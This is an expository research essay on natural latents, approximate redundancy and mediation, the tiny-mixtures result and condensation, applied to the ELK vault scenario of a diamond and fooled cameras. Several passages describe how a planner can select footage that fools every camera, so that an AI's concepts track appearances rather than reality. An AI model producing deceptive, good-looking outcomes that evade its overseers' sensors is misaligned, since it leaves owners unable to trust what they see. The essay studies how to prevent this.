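A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas. You can measure the temperature from any one region of the gas (redundancy), and once you know it, the details of one region don't help you predict those of a distant one (mediation). If two models each have a natural latent over the same observations, each latent determines the other.

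The paper also shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose a person's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and they want a guarantee that it is a function of the AI's latent, whatever mediator the AI uses. The AI could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ trivially explains everything it shares with X₂. It could also use X₂. The person's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

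This theorem applies to M₃. Its ten thousand coefficients determine everything in the room, so together they mediate between the two pictures, and any redundant human concept must be a function of them. But the theorem gives no method for finding that function, so it supports only the weak claim about translators, not the strong one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

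### Many readings from one scale

Suppose a scale under the pedestal weighs the stone many times. Before any readings, the owner's estimate of its weight W is 100 grams with a standard deviation of 10, and each reading adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. X₁ is one batch of 100 readings and X₂ is another. Given W, the batches are independent, so W satisfies mediation exactly.

The stone's weight doesn't satisfy redundancy, because each batch of readings determines it only to within about a gram. The answer to "Is the stone heavier than 100 grams?" comes closer. Answers based on the two batch averages differ about 4.5% of the time, or about 0.45% with 10,000 readings per batch. The answer is therefore nearly redundant, so any latent in an AI that mediates between the batches must nearly determine it.

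Wentworth and Lorell measure "nearly" in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. After seeing one batch, an observer has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines a batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

A looser version of redundancy asks only how much one batch adds to what the other already reveals about W. Using both batches halves the variance of the estimate, which is worth ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. That stays true with 100 readings or 10,000. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that this isn't a peculiarity of scales. For any latent and any two observations,

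R₁ + R₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and each R is the part of Λ that one observation leaves for the other to reveal. The final term is the mediation error. For Gaussian observations that are almost identical but not quite, a latent that explains all of their agreement must leave at least about half a bit on each side. The post describes an exchange between the two errors. In one case, leaving 7% of the agreement unexplained reduces the leftover by 40%. But neither error can reach zero unless the other becomes large, and the best balance still leaves up to about a fifth of a bit of each.

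Exact natural latents hardly ever exist in a noisy world. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair bit and a copy that is replaced by a random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is now possible, so no informative function of one bit is certain to equal a function of the other.

### A fake that fools both cameras

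Developers can test redundancy in ordinary scenes by showing each camera's picture to a different group of people. "The diamond is there" passes this test if both groups give the same correct answers. If the model allows it, developers can also test whether the AI's latent mediates by fixing the latent and sampling pictures. This is harder when they don't know which part of the network to treat as the latent.

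Neither test separates the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose both cameras always agree, and a convincing fake is on the pedestal in one scene in a million. Then "both cameras show a diamond" is exactly redundant, and "the diamond is there" is redundant to within about 0.00002 bits. The theorem therefore applies to both concepts, with a slightly smaller error for the wrong one, which describes only what the cameras show. The difference is harmless on average, but it matters when a planner searches for good-looking footage.

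Adding a sensor that nobody can fool doesn't solve the problem, because redundancy requires the camera alone to be enough. The owner could instead choose observations that nobody plans to make, such as chemical tests on the two halves of the stone. Each test would reveal whether the stone is real, so redundancy would hold even after a theft. But agreement would then fail, because the AI has represented the theft and expects glass, while the owner expects diamond.

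### Tiny mixtures

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) shows that it does not tolerate small differences between forecasts, at least when the difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Let X₁ be a message of a million random bits that enters a channel, and let X₂ be the million bits that come out. In world P₀, the channel works and X₂ copies X₁. In world Q₀, the channel is broken and X₂ is random noise unrelated to X₁. One agent gives P₀ a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ and Q₀ a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and the other agent does the reverse.

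- For the agent who trusts the channel, the message is a natural latent to within about 2⁻³⁰ bits.
- For the agent who thinks the channel is broken, a latent that contains nothing at all is natural to within about 2⁻³⁰ bits.
- The divergence between their forecasts is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for a system with two million bits.

Yet one latent contains a million bits and the other contains none. Changing the numbers can bring both latents arbitrarily close to perfect while the gap between them grows exponentially relative to the divergence.

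This matters for the vault because a search can supply the 50 bits. For a typical plan, the owner and the AI may agree that the picture almost certainly comes from the real pedestal. But a planner that picks one plan out of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, can find one for which the AI is nearly certain that the link is broken. If the owner notices nothing odd about that plan, the owner's and the AI's forecasts then differ in the same way as the two agents' forecasts.

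The post suggests three responses. Researchers could measure closeness in some other way, require natural latents to survive small updates, or define them relative to a single true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. A later addition to the post develops the second idea, using a latent built by *resampling*, or drawing a new value for each observation given all the others. For the channel, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but given the same value of the latent, the agents' forecasts of X differ by only about 100 bits on average. The addition also proves a general bound, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

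*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent is natural for a mixture of several distributions and stays natural when the weights change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. A developer could mix scenes with working cameras and scenes with hacked ones, then keep only the latents that stay natural under every change of weights. But the developer would have to include the right kind of hacking in the mixture.

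Commenters on the tiny-mixtures post questioned whether the failure is a problem. A short paper with a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, so a small update *should* sometimes produce new concepts. One commenter thought that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the working and broken channels, plus a probability for each. This reply seems the most useful for the vault, because an AI like that would have a variable for whether the camera is working. But the translation theorem doesn't imply this structure, so it would be an added requirement on the class. Another commenter doubted that the data behind human and AI models differ in this way. That doubt is plausible for ordinary footage, but not for plans that a search has selected.

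### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the resources needed to store and find information. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains that ordinary compression exploits the structure of a whole set of outcomes to encode it as briefly as possible. Condensation also requires the stored information to be arranged so that someone can answer a typical question by looking at a small part of it. *Condensation and Relevance* calls this property local relevance.

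Suppose two questions have answers of 10 bits each, and the answers share 4 bits.

| Arrangement | Total stored | Read for one question |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| A separate note for each answer | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| The shared 4 bits, plus 6 private bits for each answer | 16 bits | 10 bits |

The last arrangement is a perfect condensation, since no other arrangement would require storing or reading less information. The shared part acts as a concept. For two answers, it is also an exact natural latent. Recovering an answer requires reading only as much information as the answer contains, so each answer must determine the shared part (redundancy). The stored total contains no duplicate information, so the private parts must be independent given the shared part (mediation). Two perfect condensations of the same answers therefore have equivalent shared parts.

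With more questions, condensation allows a separate latent for every group of answers that has something in common. One latent might capture what all the vault's cameras share, and another what only the two facing the door share. A single natural latent must be readable from every observation, so it would miss whatever only those two cameras share. But the number of possible groups grows quickly, to more than a billion for thirty questions, so nobody could check a large model by scoring all of them.

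Condensation instead requires both the AI and the person to arrange their knowledge almost as economically as possible for answering the same set of questions. M₁ meets this requirement for the question about the pedestal because one variable contains the answer, while M₃ fails because answering takes all ten thousand coefficients. A class defined this way therefore excludes M₃, the model on which method A failed. But if a network computes all its coefficients anyway, reading them all may require nothing extra, in which case training would not favor M₁. The noisy copy of a bit has no exact natural latent and therefore no perfect condensation, so any guarantee for realistic data has to rely on approximate versions.

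### Who expects trained systems to qualify

Wentworth and Lorell expect human and AI concepts to overlap a great deal. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a baby must already have most of the concept before hearing the word. They also cite interpretable structure in neural networks and the success of merging separately trained ones. In theory, they argue, a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observations have in common, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. This argument supports expecting natural latents where a network has a bottleneck, but it gives little reason to expect them in M₃, whose channel is wide enough for the entire room. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* they accept that an AI's ontology could in principle have no faithful mapping to ours, but they don't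 expect it.

Trask (2026) argues in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks converge on similar representations. He reports that Cheng and colleagues found different language models' representations so similar that a rotation and a change of scale could connect one model to another. If this holds widely, someone who finds "diamond" in one language model can carry the result over to the next, which would make the class of world models a method must handle much smaller in practice. But the similarity doesn't identify the concept in the first model, because two networks related by a rotation may both mix the diamond with the lamp.

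Sceptics reply that these networks learned from similar text, code and photographs, all made by people at a human scale, so their agreement shows little about systems trained on other data. Evidence from brains is also mixed. *Complete or Sparse* notes that many identifiability theories predict that each neuron responds to a mixture of causes, but some learned representations with one variable per cause have matched individual neurons in a macaque's visual cortex.

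Another objection is that there are too many natural latents. An agent in a complicated world might have latents at every scale, most of which nobody cares about, and the conditions don't distinguish the ones that matter. One answer is that important latents tend to be natural over larger parts of the world, but a diamond in a vault is a small part of the world and its owner still cares about it.

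Christiano and colleagues are less optimistic about the AI's side of the translation because they worry about messy representations. Experiments on networks trained only on vault footage, with planted thefts that fool every camera, would be more informative than further comparisons of language models. Researchers would know the truth about each planted theft, so they could check whether the latents that mediate between cameras also separate a real diamond from a fake.
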